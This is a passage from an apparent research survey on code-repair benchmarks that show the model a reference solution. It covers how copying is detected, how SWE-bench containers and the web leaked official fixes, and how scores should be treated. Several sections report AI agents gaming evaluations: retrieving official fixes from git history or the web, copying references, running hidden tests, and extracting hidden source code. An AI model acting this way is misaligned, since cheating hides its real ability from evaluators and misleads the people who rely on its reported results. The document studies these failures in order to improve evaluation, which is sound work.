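| None | 52.0% (3.75) | 41.5% (5.07) | 20.3% (4.08) | 16.8% (4.73) | 6.8% (3.64) |
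| Tutor guidance | 61.4% (2.21) | 50.9% (2.95) | 27.1% (1.83) | 26.7% (1.94) | 16.8% (2.04) |
| Solution description | 55.6% (4.07) | 47.4% (5.64) | 21.3% (4.49) | 16.7% (4.39) | 7.7% (3.63) |
| Failing tests | 49.7% (4.37) | 42.2% (6.36) | 19.4% (5.29) | 15.1% (5.11) | 7.5% (4.01) |

Guidance helped every model by 7 to 10 percentage points and made the repairs much smaller. The solution description helped less, and the repairs by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant became larger. A model can't hand in a description as its answer, but it can write a new program from one. Withholding the code therefore prevents copying but not regeneration. (The sizes cover only the programs that each model repaired, so some of the differences may come from which programs those were.)

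CREF itself is a repair method that gives the help in stages. The model starts with the guidance, gets the solution description if its program fails, and then gets the failing tests. GPT-4 repaired 76.6% of the programs this way. Some of the gain comes from having three attempts, but without help GPT-4 repaired only 66.5% even when it had five tries and needed just one to succeed, so the staged help added at least 10 points.

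When a prompt includes a tutor's guidance, the tutor has already found the fault, so the score mostly measures whether the model can act on a hint. Tutors also have to write a hint for each of the 1,239 programs, whereas 35 solution descriptions cover all the problems. However, Yang and colleagues found ambiguities in one of the solution descriptions and in the statements of two problems. After they fixed these, GPT-4's result with CREF on those two problems rose from 47.0% to 76.7%.

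### A classmate's program

In *Peer-aided Repairer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024) included in the prompt a complete correct program by a classmate of the student whose code was being repaired. They tested their system, PaR, on 682 faulty C programs from a data structures course, each of which differed from the student's own correction by at most five lines.

PaR chooses the classmate's program by adding four equally weighted scores. One compares which tests the student's program passes with which tests the classmate's earlier, faulty attempt passed. The other three measure how closely the classmate's correct program resembles the student's in data flow, syntax tree and wording, once the variables have standard names. The model has to return a whole program, and an item counts as repaired if at least three of five attempts pass all the tests.

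With the classmate's program in the prompt, ChatGPT repaired 259 programs, up from 165 without it, and Code Llama repaired 225, up from 63. The models could have copied the classmate's program every time, because it passes every test. Zhao and colleagues write that further analysis confirmed that PaR repairs programs and doesn't generate new ones, but they don't report how often the models copied. The only evidence they publish is two examples. In one, the student had made three changes to correct the program, and the model made only the one that was needed.

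The results contain some indirect evidence. ChatGPT can't have copied in most of its attempts on more than 259 of the 682 programs, since it would then have repaired more. When the prompt also gave the numbers of the faulty lines, Code Llama's total rose from 225 to 301. Line numbers are useless to a model that returns the classmate's program, so many of those 301 were probably real repairs. (ChatGPT's total fell slightly, to 245.)

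PaR also makes copies harder to detect because it deliberately picks a reference program close to the faulty one, and a two-sided check is least reliable when the two programs are close.

### Other learners' corrections

LSGen, a tutoring system that Dai and colleagues built in 2026, includes in the prompt five corrections that other learners made to their programs for the same problem. Each correction is shown as a diff, which marks deleted lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and comes with a language model's explanation of the fault. The model must return a repaired program with as few changes as possible and a list of the faults it found.

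To choose the five corrections, LSGen turns every program into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Let h(c) be the vector of the program to repair, and h(w) and h(r) those of another learner's faulty and corrected programs. The difference h(r) − h(w) then represents that learner's edit. LSGen applies the edit to the new program and measures how close the result comes to the other learner's corrected program:

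```
score = similarity( h(c) + h(r) − h(w),  h(r) )
```

The five pairs with the highest scores go into the prompt.

The researchers' benchmark, LPR-Bench, has 407 faulty programs. GPT-4o repaired 18% of them without help, 41% with five complete correct programs chosen by PaR's method, and 81% with the diffs and explanations. It repaired 91% when failed repairs triggered a new search, for up to three more rounds. The 18% is low partly because the researchers had removed every program that GPT-4o repaired more than once in three attempts.

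A diff is harder to copy than a program because the changed lines alone rarely form a complete solution. But by default, git diffs also include three unchanged lines on each side of a change, which can be most of a short program. A model could then rebuild the other learner's solution by dropping the lines marked with a minus sign. Dai and colleagues report no test for copying.

More seriously, the search could find the learner's own correction. The researchers built the database from submissions to the same problems as the test programs, and they don't say whether they removed the test learners' submissions. If the learner's own pair is in the database, w is the same program as c, so h(c) and h(w) cancel and the score reaches its maximum. The search would then rank that pair first, and its diff would be the answer. Excluding each learner's own submissions would prevent this.

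### Asking what was wrong

The list of faults can serve as a test for copying, although Dai and colleagues didn't use it that way. A correct program copied from the prompt will pass the tests, but it doesn't contain a list of the faults in the learner's program.

The researchers compared each model's list of faults with one that GPT-4o had drafted and three programmers had corrected. They used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether two descriptions referred to the same fault, and its judgments agreed with those of human evaluators on 93% of pairs. Descriptions counted only if the repaired program passed every test, so dividing the published recall by the share of programs repaired gives the average share of faults a model listed for the programs it repaired. Each cell below gives the share of programs repaired, then this average.

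| Model | No reference | Five correct programs | Five diffs with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18%, 69% | 41%, 72% | 81%, 57% |
| Claude 4 | 18%, 68% | 38%, 72% | 81%, 57% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6%, 56% | 37%, 26% | 46%, 49% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 4%, 21% | 23%, 10% | 55%, 36% |

When the prompt included complete correct programs, the two small models repaired more than five times as many programs, but the share of faults they named fell by about half. This would be expected if many of the repairs were copies. The two large models showed no such drop.

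Other explanations are possible. The additional programs may have had faults that were harder to describe, and a small model may neglect its second task when the prompt is long. The figures without a reference come from only 26 programs for Qwen and 17 for CodeLlama. The results with diffs are harder to interpret, because the diffs came with explanations that a model could reword.

### Marking the first mistake

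A test can also require the model to locate the error without repairing it. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to train models. A stronger model, the teacher, receives a problem, a correct reference and a smaller model's solution with numbered lines. It decides whether the solution is correct and, if not, returns the number of the first mistaken line. The prompt for code tells the teacher not to count a valid algorithm as a mistake because it differs from the reference.

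Returning the reference would earn no credit in this design, because the answer is a line number in the faulty program. But a reference that closely resembles the faulty program still reveals the answer. Reference A differs from `total` only in the loop line, so any text comparison will find that line. With reference B, the model has to work out what the loop does.

Han and colleagues measured the teachers' accuracy on 100 solutions to mathematical problems, half of them incorrect. Given a correct reference, an unnamed leading model judged 92 solutions correctly, Qwen3-32B judged 91 and Gemma3-27B judged 93. The models differed more in locating the mistake. The leading model came within one sentence of the human annotators' choice in 80% of cases, Qwen in 57% and Gemma in 52%. The study did not measure the teachers' accuracy on code.

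A model that finds the faulty line may still be unable to repair it. For example, it could point to the loop in `total` and then change the 1 to a 2. Some faults have no faulty line, such as the missing input statement in the CodeApex program about letters, and others have several possible locations. Someone who would start the sum from `xs[0]` might reasonably mark `s = 0` in `total`. Cliff's prompt also includes an instruction for the teacher to ignore faults that affect only rare inputs, which a repair benchmark would have to drop. In a program as short as `total`, a random guess at the faulty line would be right one time in five.

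### Choosing among fixes

In a multiple-choice test, the correct fix can be in the prompt as long as nothing identifies it. *CodeMMLU* (Manh, Chau et al., 2024) includes 76 such questions based on QuixBugs, a collection of small faulty programs in Python and Java. The model receives a faulty program and several possible fixes, and answers with the letter of the fix it chooses. The researchers derived the correct fix by comparing the faulty and corrected programs. A language model wrote the incorrect fixes, and the researchers ran them to make sure that each one runs but passes at most half of the tests.

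Copying doesn't help here, but a model that picks at random among the four options still gets about 19 of the 76 questions right. With only 76 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Some models also favor certain letters. Manh and colleagues tested this on their code completion questions, which have the same format. CodeLlama-7B-Python got none of them right when the correct answer was A, and 90% right when it was B. GPT-4o varied much less, between 70% and 80%. A benchmark could ask each question four times, with the correct fix in a different position each time, and give credit only if all four answers are correct. Random guessing would then earn credit on about one question in 256.

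The larger drawback of multiple choice is that the model doesn't have to find the fault or write a fix. It can try each option on an example and eliminate those that fail, which is easier when the wrong fixes fail at least half of the tests. On the completion questions, models that could write a working program often chose the wrong option, and some that chose correctly couldn't write one. The researchers didn't make this comparison for repair, but the completion results suggest that a multiple-choice score is a poor substitute for a repair score.

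### Altered and mismatched references

Benchmark designers who keep a reference solution in the prompt can choose one that makes copying easier to detect. The controls below are proposals for repair benchmarks.

**A different algorithm.** The benchmark could pick the correct submission that is least like the faulty program, the opposite of what PaR does. A copy of that submission would still pass the tests, so a copy check would still be needed. But real repairs would rarely match the reference, and a two-sided check would work well. However, a distant reference probably helps less with real repairs. When Zhao and colleagues replaced PaR's selection method with others, ChatGPT repaired as few as 219 programs instead of 259.

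The reference can be written in **another language**. If the faulty program is in C++ and the reference is in Python, a verbatim copy won't compile, so it fails the tests without a copy check. But a model can still translate the reference. In C++, the body of reference B becomes `return accumulate(xs.begin(), xs.end(), 0);`, which passes the tests, and a check that compares text or tokens would miss it. This design therefore needs an edit limit or a score for how much of the faulty program the model keeps.

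A benchmark could also show the model a solution to a different problem and label it correct. For example, the prompt for `total`, which should sum a list, could contain a program that returns the largest element. A model that copies it will return 5 for `[5, 2, 3]` instead of 10 and fail. No correct repair can match this program, so a rule that rejects exact copies would never reject a correct repair. The benchmark could also compare the results with a run that has no reference. If a model repairs 60 of 100 programs without a reference and 50 with the wrong one, and returns the wrong program 8 times, copying explains at most 8 of the 10 lost repairs. The others would be due to distraction or chance.

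A test that shows the model a program for a different problem would probably underestimate how often the model copies a suitable reference. If the task is to add up a list, a model that checks whether the program fits the problem will reject one that finds the largest element, but might still copy one that computes the sum.

A reference solution for the right problem that contains a planted fault is harder to dismiss than one for a different problem. For `total`, the reference could be `return sum(xs[:-1])`, which leaves out the last element. If the model's output also leaves it out, the model has probably copied at least that part.

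Han and colleagues ran a similar control by giving their teacher models an incorrect reference for the mathematical problems. Gemma's accuracy in judging solutions fell from 93% to 51%, no better than chance, and Qwen's fell from 91% to 60%. The leading model's accuracy fell less, from 92% to 81%. A planted fault might therefore expose copying by weaker models more often than by strong ones, which could correct the fault and copy the rest of the reference.

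## Correct answers that reach the model by accident

Fu and colleagues chose to show the model a correct program. In benchmarks built from real software projects, a model can also come across one by accident.

SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, has 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, often a user's bug report, and a snapshot of the project from before its developers resolved the issue. The developers' own change is the reference solution, and the model's patch must pass the tests they wrote for that change. The model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. It works inside a container, an isolated copy of the project and the software it needs.

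The agent should have to work out the fix itself. But the official fix is public, and evaluators have found it in issue texts, in the project history inside the containers, and in installed software.

### Fixes in the issue text

Users who report a bug sometimes include the code that would fix it. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 GPT-4 patches that passed all of SWE-bench's tests. For 82 of them (33%), the issue or the comments below it already contained the solution. The share was about the same on two smaller sets of tasks, SWE-bench Lite (18 of 54 passing patches) and SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112). Engineers had screened the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests.

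These numbers show how often GPT-4 could have copied a suggestion, but it might have solved some of the 82 tasks without one. Whether using a suggestion is cheating is also debatable, because a developer would read the issue too. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found several Verified issues that described the official fix verbatim. They call this arguably allowable but say it makes the tasks essentially trivial.

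### Fixes in the project history and on the web

Most projects track changes with Git, which stores earlier versions of the code. A container should hold the history only up to the time of the issue, but many also held later changes, including the official fix. *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, had this fault. Adams, Patankar and Martin recount in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the AI company Poolside noticed it when the score of a model in training jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists leaks through stored history or web search as a weakness of all four agent benchmarks the company used.

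The largest count comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and sells its own model, Composer. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an AI auditor read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 tasks, without knowing which attempts had passed. The agent had found the official fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the stored history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

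Removing the answers lowers scores by much less than 63%. When Cursor blocked access to both the history and the web, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 103 tasks. The agent had retrieved the fix in roughly 400 of its successes, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar proportion. One leading model copied official fixes verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked GitHub.

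*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed only the later history from SWE-Bench Pro. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, where earlier cleaning had covered only the Python projects. None of the eight models in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored higher afterwards.

| Study | Benchmark | Model | Removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Pro | Composer 2.5 | History and web | 20.7 |
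| Jain | Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | History and web | 14.1 |
| Jain | Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | History and web | Under 1 |
| *Dissecting model behavior* | Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | History | 6.9 |
| *Dissecting model behavior* | Pro | GPT-5.4 | History | 3.3 |
| Jain | Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | History and web | 9.1 |
| Jain | Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | History and web | 4.3 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | History | 8.0 |

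The two studies got different results for the same models. Opus 4.6's score barely fell in Cursor's test but fell 6.9 points in the other, even though Cursor removed more. The agent software and the prompts differed, and Jain notes that agents looked for the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping. A leak's effect on the score therefore depends on the setup as well as the model.

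### Fixes in installed software

A container can also hold a corrected copy of the program being repaired. In one task from Jain's audit, the agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The installed copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it toward searching for the solution.

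*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a more complete leak in a SWE-Bench Pro task, where the container held both the corrected source files and the hidden tests. The agent ran those tests and checked that its own files matched the corrected ones byte for byte. The patch it submitted was the official fix. Each source describes a single case, and neither reports how often such leaks occur.

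### What the maintainers changed

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from their containers, and they did further cleanup in early 2026. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, Dan and colleagues removed the history and blocked all network access during the attempt except the connection to the model. They also apply each patch to a fresh container before testing it, so that nothing else the agent changed can affect the result.

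They also rewrote instructions that gave away the solution. One had told the agent which block of code to change in a decryption function. The new version specifies only the error the program should report when decryption fails. Such leaks were hard to judge, though, and engineers rejected 26 automated flags for them, more than for any other fault.

Altogether, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of these (99.4%). Scores are this high even with the leaks closed, partly because the repairs also removed faults that had made correct patches fail. The benchmark can still separate weaker systems, the lowest of which scored 87.2%, but it can do little to rank the best ones.

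OpenAI no longer recommends either of the older benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and suggested Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In July it withdrew that advice after estimating that about 30% of the original Pro tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

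Sealing a container doesn't stop a model from reproducing fixes it saw in training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for some Verified tasks. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that V2 has the same weakness, because its fixes are public and older than the models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this problem: collecting tasks created after a model's training cutoff, and having experts write new tasks whose solutions stay private.

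### Reading the agent's record

An agent's record lists the commands it ran and the files it read. Evaluators can use this evidence, which CodeApex lacked, to check whether the agent opened the official fix before writing its patch.

The simplest check works like the exact-match rule. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) counts a successful run as failed if its record contains either of two commands for viewing project history. This also rejects runs in which the agent read old history for background and then worked out the repair itself.

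Comparing the files as well can distinguish copying from ordinary research. *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes two cases involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the agent found a published module for the Ansible project and put it in its own copy of the project, and matching file hashes confirmed that the contents were identical. In the other, it used public code from the plotting library Matplotlib as a guide for controls that the researchers had newly specified, and the record does not show it copying the answer.

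Long records take people a long time to read, so evaluators increasingly give them to language models. Mohl and colleagues tested how well this works on records from several benchmarks. One of their four scanners checked for access to the answer, including through revealing prompts and apparent memorization. With GPT-5.4, it flagged 70% of the records in which human graders found a clear violation and 16% of the others. Because most records had no violation, only about 40% of its flags were correct. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 60% of the flags were correct, but the scanner found only 42% of the violations.

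Even these figures may overstate the scanners' accuracy, since the graders could see the scanners' output while judging. Scanners can help evaluators choose which records to read, but they are too unreliable to reject patches automatically.

### Suspicious patches judged independent

The security firm Endor Labs, which tests agents on real vulnerabilities in open-source projects, combines both kinds of evidence to look for copying. The firm describes its own method in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) but gives no error rates.

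The software flags a patch if its similarity to the official fix is at least 0.90, or if it contains at least 70% of the part of that fix that closes the security hole. Compagna doesn't say how the firm calculates similarity. The software also flags a patch if the record of the attempt shows access to the fix, if comments or unusual strings match the official ones, or if the patch passes tests that are nearly impossible to pass without having seen the fix. A language model then reviews the record of each flagged attempt step by step and gives a verdict with reasons. Compagna also mentions manual inspection, but doesn't describe it.

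The firm lists seven flagged patches for GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which it cleared. One, for the project django-rest-registration, matched the official fix character for character. The patch was two lines that set two variables. The task description named both variables, and the existing code already contained the function that calculated the first and showed how to use the second. As with reference A for `total`, a programmer who understood the fault would very likely write the same two lines. According to the record, the agent read the file, reproduced the error, wrote the two lines and ran the tests. The agent also wrote its own test to check that the program rejects altered data.

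Endor Labs flagged another patch for signs of memorization, although its similarity was only 0.57. The patch fixed a flaw in how the web framework Django matches addresses. The agent used a different kind of loop from the official fix and, according to the record, worked through six test failures before it succeeded. Two other systems also solved this task, but Endor Labs disqualified their patches for cheating.

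The records are good evidence that the agent didn't look up either fix during the test, but weaker evidence that it hadn't memorized them. Compagna argues that a memorized answer would not have come with the extra test, but a model that remembered two lines of code could still reproduce the error and write a test afterwards. The debugging in the Django case is stronger evidence against memorization, because an agent that remembered the whole fix would have been less likely to fail six times.

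### Tests that reward resemblance

A benchmark can also make the opposite error and reject a correct patch because it differs too much from the official fix. This happens when the tests check details that aren't in the task description. OpenAI had engineers review 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found such tests in 49 of them (35.5%). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch that names the function differently fails. The rate is probably lower among tasks that o3 solved reliably, but those 49 alone are almost a tenth of the benchmark.

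Adding tests can make this worse. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write extra tests for all 500 Verified tasks, because the original tests let many faulty patches pass. The model saw the official fix while writing them. The researchers later had the model find and generalize any tests that depended on details of the fix, but when they inspected the results, 53 tasks still had such tests.

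One of the 53 concerned pytest, a testing tool that could crash when it displayed binary data. The official fix converts the data safely and also limits the displayed text to 42 characters. The issue doesn't require that limit, and the conversion function's default is 240, but an added test checked that the text was no longer than 42 characters. A patch that fixed the crash but kept the default could therefore fail.

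Yu and colleagues revised or removed the faulty tests before reporting their main results. They describe 53 out of 500 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches rejected. A single bad test might reject every alternative repair or none.

The corrected tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The 53 tasks make up about 11% of the benchmark but account for 501 of the rejections, or 23%. The corrected tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 45 of these tasks, compared with 206 of the other 447. The original tests for the 53 tasks may have been weaker, or some of their corrected tests may still depend on the official fix. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, but didn't report how many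 came from these tasks.

Tests of this kind also favor copying, because an agent that retrieved or remembered the official fix passes them, while one that repaired the fault in its own way may not. OpenAI saw this with GPT-5.2 on a Django task whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. Endor Labs treats a pass on such tests as suspicious, whereas an ordinary benchmark counts it as a success.

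Telling the agent about the missing detail often solves the problem, and Dan and colleagues did this for most of the affected tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They discarded tasks whose tests checked how the official fix happened to be written, because describing that detail would have given away the solution.

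## What ability a score with the reference in view measures

Fu and colleagues deliberately supplied the correct answers, unlike on SWE-bench, where agents found answers that nobody meant them to have. A model that reads the standard code is therefore doing what Fu and colleagues intended, but it is less clear what its score then measures. This is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability it is supposed to measure.

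Bean and colleagues used a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 61% targeted an ability with several parts. They recommend measuring each part separately. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, gives evaluators the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A pass rate with a reference in the prompt mixes at least three abilities.

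### Three abilities in one pass rate

Suppose the prompt contains the faulty `total` and reference B, and the model's output passes every test. The model may have traced the loop, detected that it skips the first element and corrected it without using B. This is unaided repair, which is what people usually mean by debugging.

Or the model may have learned from B that the function should add up every element, found the one the author's loop misses, and corrected the loop. It has then adapted a known solution to someone else's program. This requires understanding both programs and seeing how their parts correspond, but the model doesn't have to work out what a correct program would do.

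The third possibility is transcription, where the model returns B.

When reference A is in the prompt, a model can complete the repair by copying the one line that differs, which requires little adaptation. An item therefore tests adaptation only if its reference is fairly different from the faulty program.

Bean and colleagues suggest testing an unwanted ability separately so that it doesn't distort the measurement of another. To test copying this way, one would delete the faulty program from the prompt and leave the reference. A capable model would presumably still pass nearly every item, so a high pass rate with both programs in the prompt can't show that the model used the faulty one.

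### The case for showing a reference

Fu and colleagues included the standard code because engineers can refer to existing code. They expect scores obtained with this code in the prompt to measure a model's "comprehensive programming capabilities" and to guide the development of programming assistants. On this view, programmers adapt existing code every day, and a benchmark that always hides it tests models in an artificial situation. NAAIMES likewise advises evaluators to match the conditions of practical use as far as they can.

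Some repair tools are meant for exactly this situation. The tutoring system that Dai and colleagues built looks for causes of a learner's fault in other learners' corrections. *PathFix* (2025) describes a repair tool whose design at first assumed that the user would supply a correct reference program. (Its evaluation then showed that test cases could take the reference's place.)

Showing a model a reference solution can also separate skill at repair from knowledge of the problem. Without one, a model may fail because it doesn't know how to solve the exercise, and that failure is weak evidence about whether it can correct a program. Bean and colleagues describe a similar problem with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning. Arithmetic slips can hide good reasoning, so they recommend letting the scoring software do the calculation. Unlike a calculator, a reference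 solution is a complete answer that passes the tests unchanged, so the comparison only holds if a model gets no credit for returning it.

### The case that it says little about debugging

Much of the difficulty of debugging is finding the fault, which is much easier with a correct program for the same problem. A benchmark's reference always fits the problem and is always correct, whereas engineers rarely have a finished solution to consult, so they have to judge whether the code they find fits and which parts to trust. Someone who needs a reference in practice can't count on it being correct. *PathFix* reports that when a language model wrote references for the 40 small programs in QuixBugs, only 30 were right.

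Defenders can answer that the prompt is realistic for tutoring, because a teacher's solution fits the problem and is correct. This is a good argument for claims about tutoring systems, but not for claims about debugging in general.

Some evidence also suggests that a model can improve at one coding skill without improving at closely related ones. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, built three tasks from the source code of Django: writing a missing method, completing a half-written one, and repairing a corrupted one. They trained two open models on each task separately. Training on one task didn't carry over to the others, even though all the code came from the same project. Skill at adapting a reference might be just as separate from skill at unaided repair, although a training experiment can't show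 how strongly the two are correlated in models without such training.

CodeApex's published scores seem to show the opposite, because its eleven models rank in nearly the same order with and without the standard code. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.94 in Chinese and 0.81 in English, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. Researchers look for this kind of agreement, called convergent validity, when they suspect that two tests measure the same thing.

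The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models range from GPT-4 to chatbots that repaired almost nothing, and almost any two programming tests would rank such a group similarly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore pairs convergent validity with discriminant validity, which requires scores to agree less with tests of other abilities. To check discriminant validity here, Fu and colleagues would need transcription scores for the same models. If scores with the standard code correlated as strongly with transcription as with unaided repair, the high correlations would be no evidence that those scores measure debugging.

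### Whether copying is a wrong answer

Another objection is that the scoring is unfair to the model. Fu and colleagues' prompt includes a program labeled "standard code" and ends with a request to output only the correct code, so returning that program is a natural response. Someone who wanted a working program would be satisfied with it, and might reasonably be annoyed if the model repaired a worse one instead. Fu and colleagues do ask for corrections to the existing code, so returning the standard code isn't quite what they requested, but they don't tell the model that doing so scores zero.

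In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, addressed the same question for AI agents. They defined evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it. Copying a reference solution fits that definition, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. In NIST's account, a measurement loses its validity when the solution departs from what the evaluator intended. A copied solution can therefore be a sensible reply to the prompt and still provide no evidence of debugging ability.

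This justifies giving no credit for copies, but not keeping the rule secret. If some models read an ambiguous instruction more literally than others, the scores partly measure that difference. NIST therefore advises evaluators to include in the prompt all the rules they mean to enforce, and no others. Its own evaluators once forbade models to look up "any additional information" about a software vulnerability, although they considered it reasonable to read the program's source code. They rewrote the rule to allow this and to forbid looking up exploits, and warned that causing the required failure in some other way would count as failing the task.

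Announcing CodeApex's exact-match rule in this way would be awkward, because a model that found the best repair of `total` would have to spoil it, for example by adding a space, to avoid matching reference A. A better instruction would allow the model to read the standard code to understand the problem, but require it to correct the student's program and keep the student's method. The benchmark could then enforce this instruction by scoring how much of the student's program remains.

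The wording of the prompt would affect the results. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, believes that the wording of task instructions can influence how often models cheat. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* likewise found that models made far more unneeded edits when the prompt didn't ask them to keep edits small. Because Granite copied even when told not to, a score under a rule against copying still partly measures whether the model follows instructions.

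### What rejecting copies does to the score

Suppose a model repairs 60 of 100 faulty programs without a reference. With a reference in the prompt, 80 of its outputs pass the tests, and 30 of those are copies. The benchmark can treat the copies in three ways:

| Treatment of the 30 copies | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Mark them wrong | 50 / 100 | 50% |
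| Drop those items | 50 / 70 | 71% |

The outputs are the same in all three rows, but compared with the original 60%, the reference seems to have helped the model in the first and last rows and hurt it in the middle one.

To find out whether the reference helped with repair, one would need the score the model would have got with the reference in view but no possibility of copying it. Assume that this change would leave the other 70 outputs as they are. The 50 repairs then still count and the 20 failures still fail, but nobody knows what the model would have done on the 30 items it copied. It might have repaired none of them or all of them. With N items, R repairs that aren't copies, and K copies, the score S therefore lies in this range:

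```
R/N  ≤  S  ≤  (R + K)/N
0.50 ≤  S  ≤  0.80
```

The score without the reference, 0.60, is inside the range, so we can't tell from these totals whether the reference helped. CodeApex marks copies as wrong, so it reports the bottom of the range as if it were the score. The reported score could then fall from 0.60 to 0.50 even if the reference had made the model better at repair.

In Orvalho and colleagues' results, Granite copied the reference for 442 of 1,431 programs and repaired another 434 without copying. Its score without copying could therefore have been anywhere from 30% to 61%, depending on how many of the 442 it would have repaired itself. It repaired 48% when it wasn't shown the reference, which is within that range, so even with a count of the copies, we can't tell whether the lecturer's program helped it repair anything.

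The range also depends on the copy check being right. The lower limit would rise from 50 to 56 if 6 of the 30 supposed copies were real repairs that happened to match the reference, and it would fall if some of the 50 accepted repairs were disguised copies.

### Why dropping the copied items doesn't solve the problem

Dropping copied items can bias the score, even though it neither rewards nor punishes the copying. The 71% is the success rate on the remaining items only. It would be right for the whole benchmark if the model could have repaired the other 30 equally often without copying, and there is little reason to expect that. A model may well copy when it can't find the fault, in which case the dropped items are the hard ones and 71% is too high. If the copy check mostly catches independent repairs of small faults, the dropped items are the easy ones and 71% is too low.

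In the extreme case, a model repairs 50 of 100 programs and copies the reference for the 50 it can't repair. Dropping the copies from the score gives it 50 out of 50, or 100%, while a better model that repairs 70 and never copies gets 70%. The two scores also cover different sets of programs, so they aren't comparable.

METR had to decide how to score cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one task extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. R&D World reports that discarding the attempts removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval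 from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The more copies there are, the more the choice matters. The range above is K/N wide, and dropping the copies can't raise the score by more than K/N compared with marking them wrong. NIST's reviewers found that on Cybench, a set of security challenges, at least 0.3% of attempts had succeeded through cheating. At about that rate, all three treatments give almost the same score. NIST advises that evaluators may discard violations if they are rare, but should consider marking them as failures if they are common. At Granite's rate of 31%, marking them as failures is better than discarding them because it at least doesn't reward copying, but the resulting score is still only a lower limit.

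### What a benchmark should publish

Readers can calculate the range only if the benchmark publishes its scores before and after the copy check, along with the number of copies. They also need the score without the reference for comparison. NIST's transcript reviewers can attach an "unintended solution" flag to a score, which keeps the original result on record alongside the flag.

Totals alone can still mislead. The 60 repairs without the reference could include all 30 of the items that the model later copied, or none of them:

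| | Repaired without reference: 30 copied items | Repaired without reference: other 70 | Repaired with reference: other 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Second case | 0 | 60 | 50 |

On the 70 items that it didn't copy, the model repaired 20 more programs with the reference in the first case and 10 fewer in the second. Both cases produce the same published totals, but results for each item would distinguish them. Those results would also show the best evidence of adaptation, which is items that the model repeatedly failed without the reference but repaired with it by making a small change that wasn't a copy.

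The benchmark should also publish the distance from each faulty program to its reference, because a match means little when the two are close. Here is how the example might look with distances added:

| Distance to reference | Items | Passed without reference | Identical to reference without seeing it | Passed with reference | Marked as copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 edits | 40 | 30 | 8 | 36 | 18 |
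| 11 to 50 edits | 30 | 18 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| More than 50 edits | 30 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 6 |

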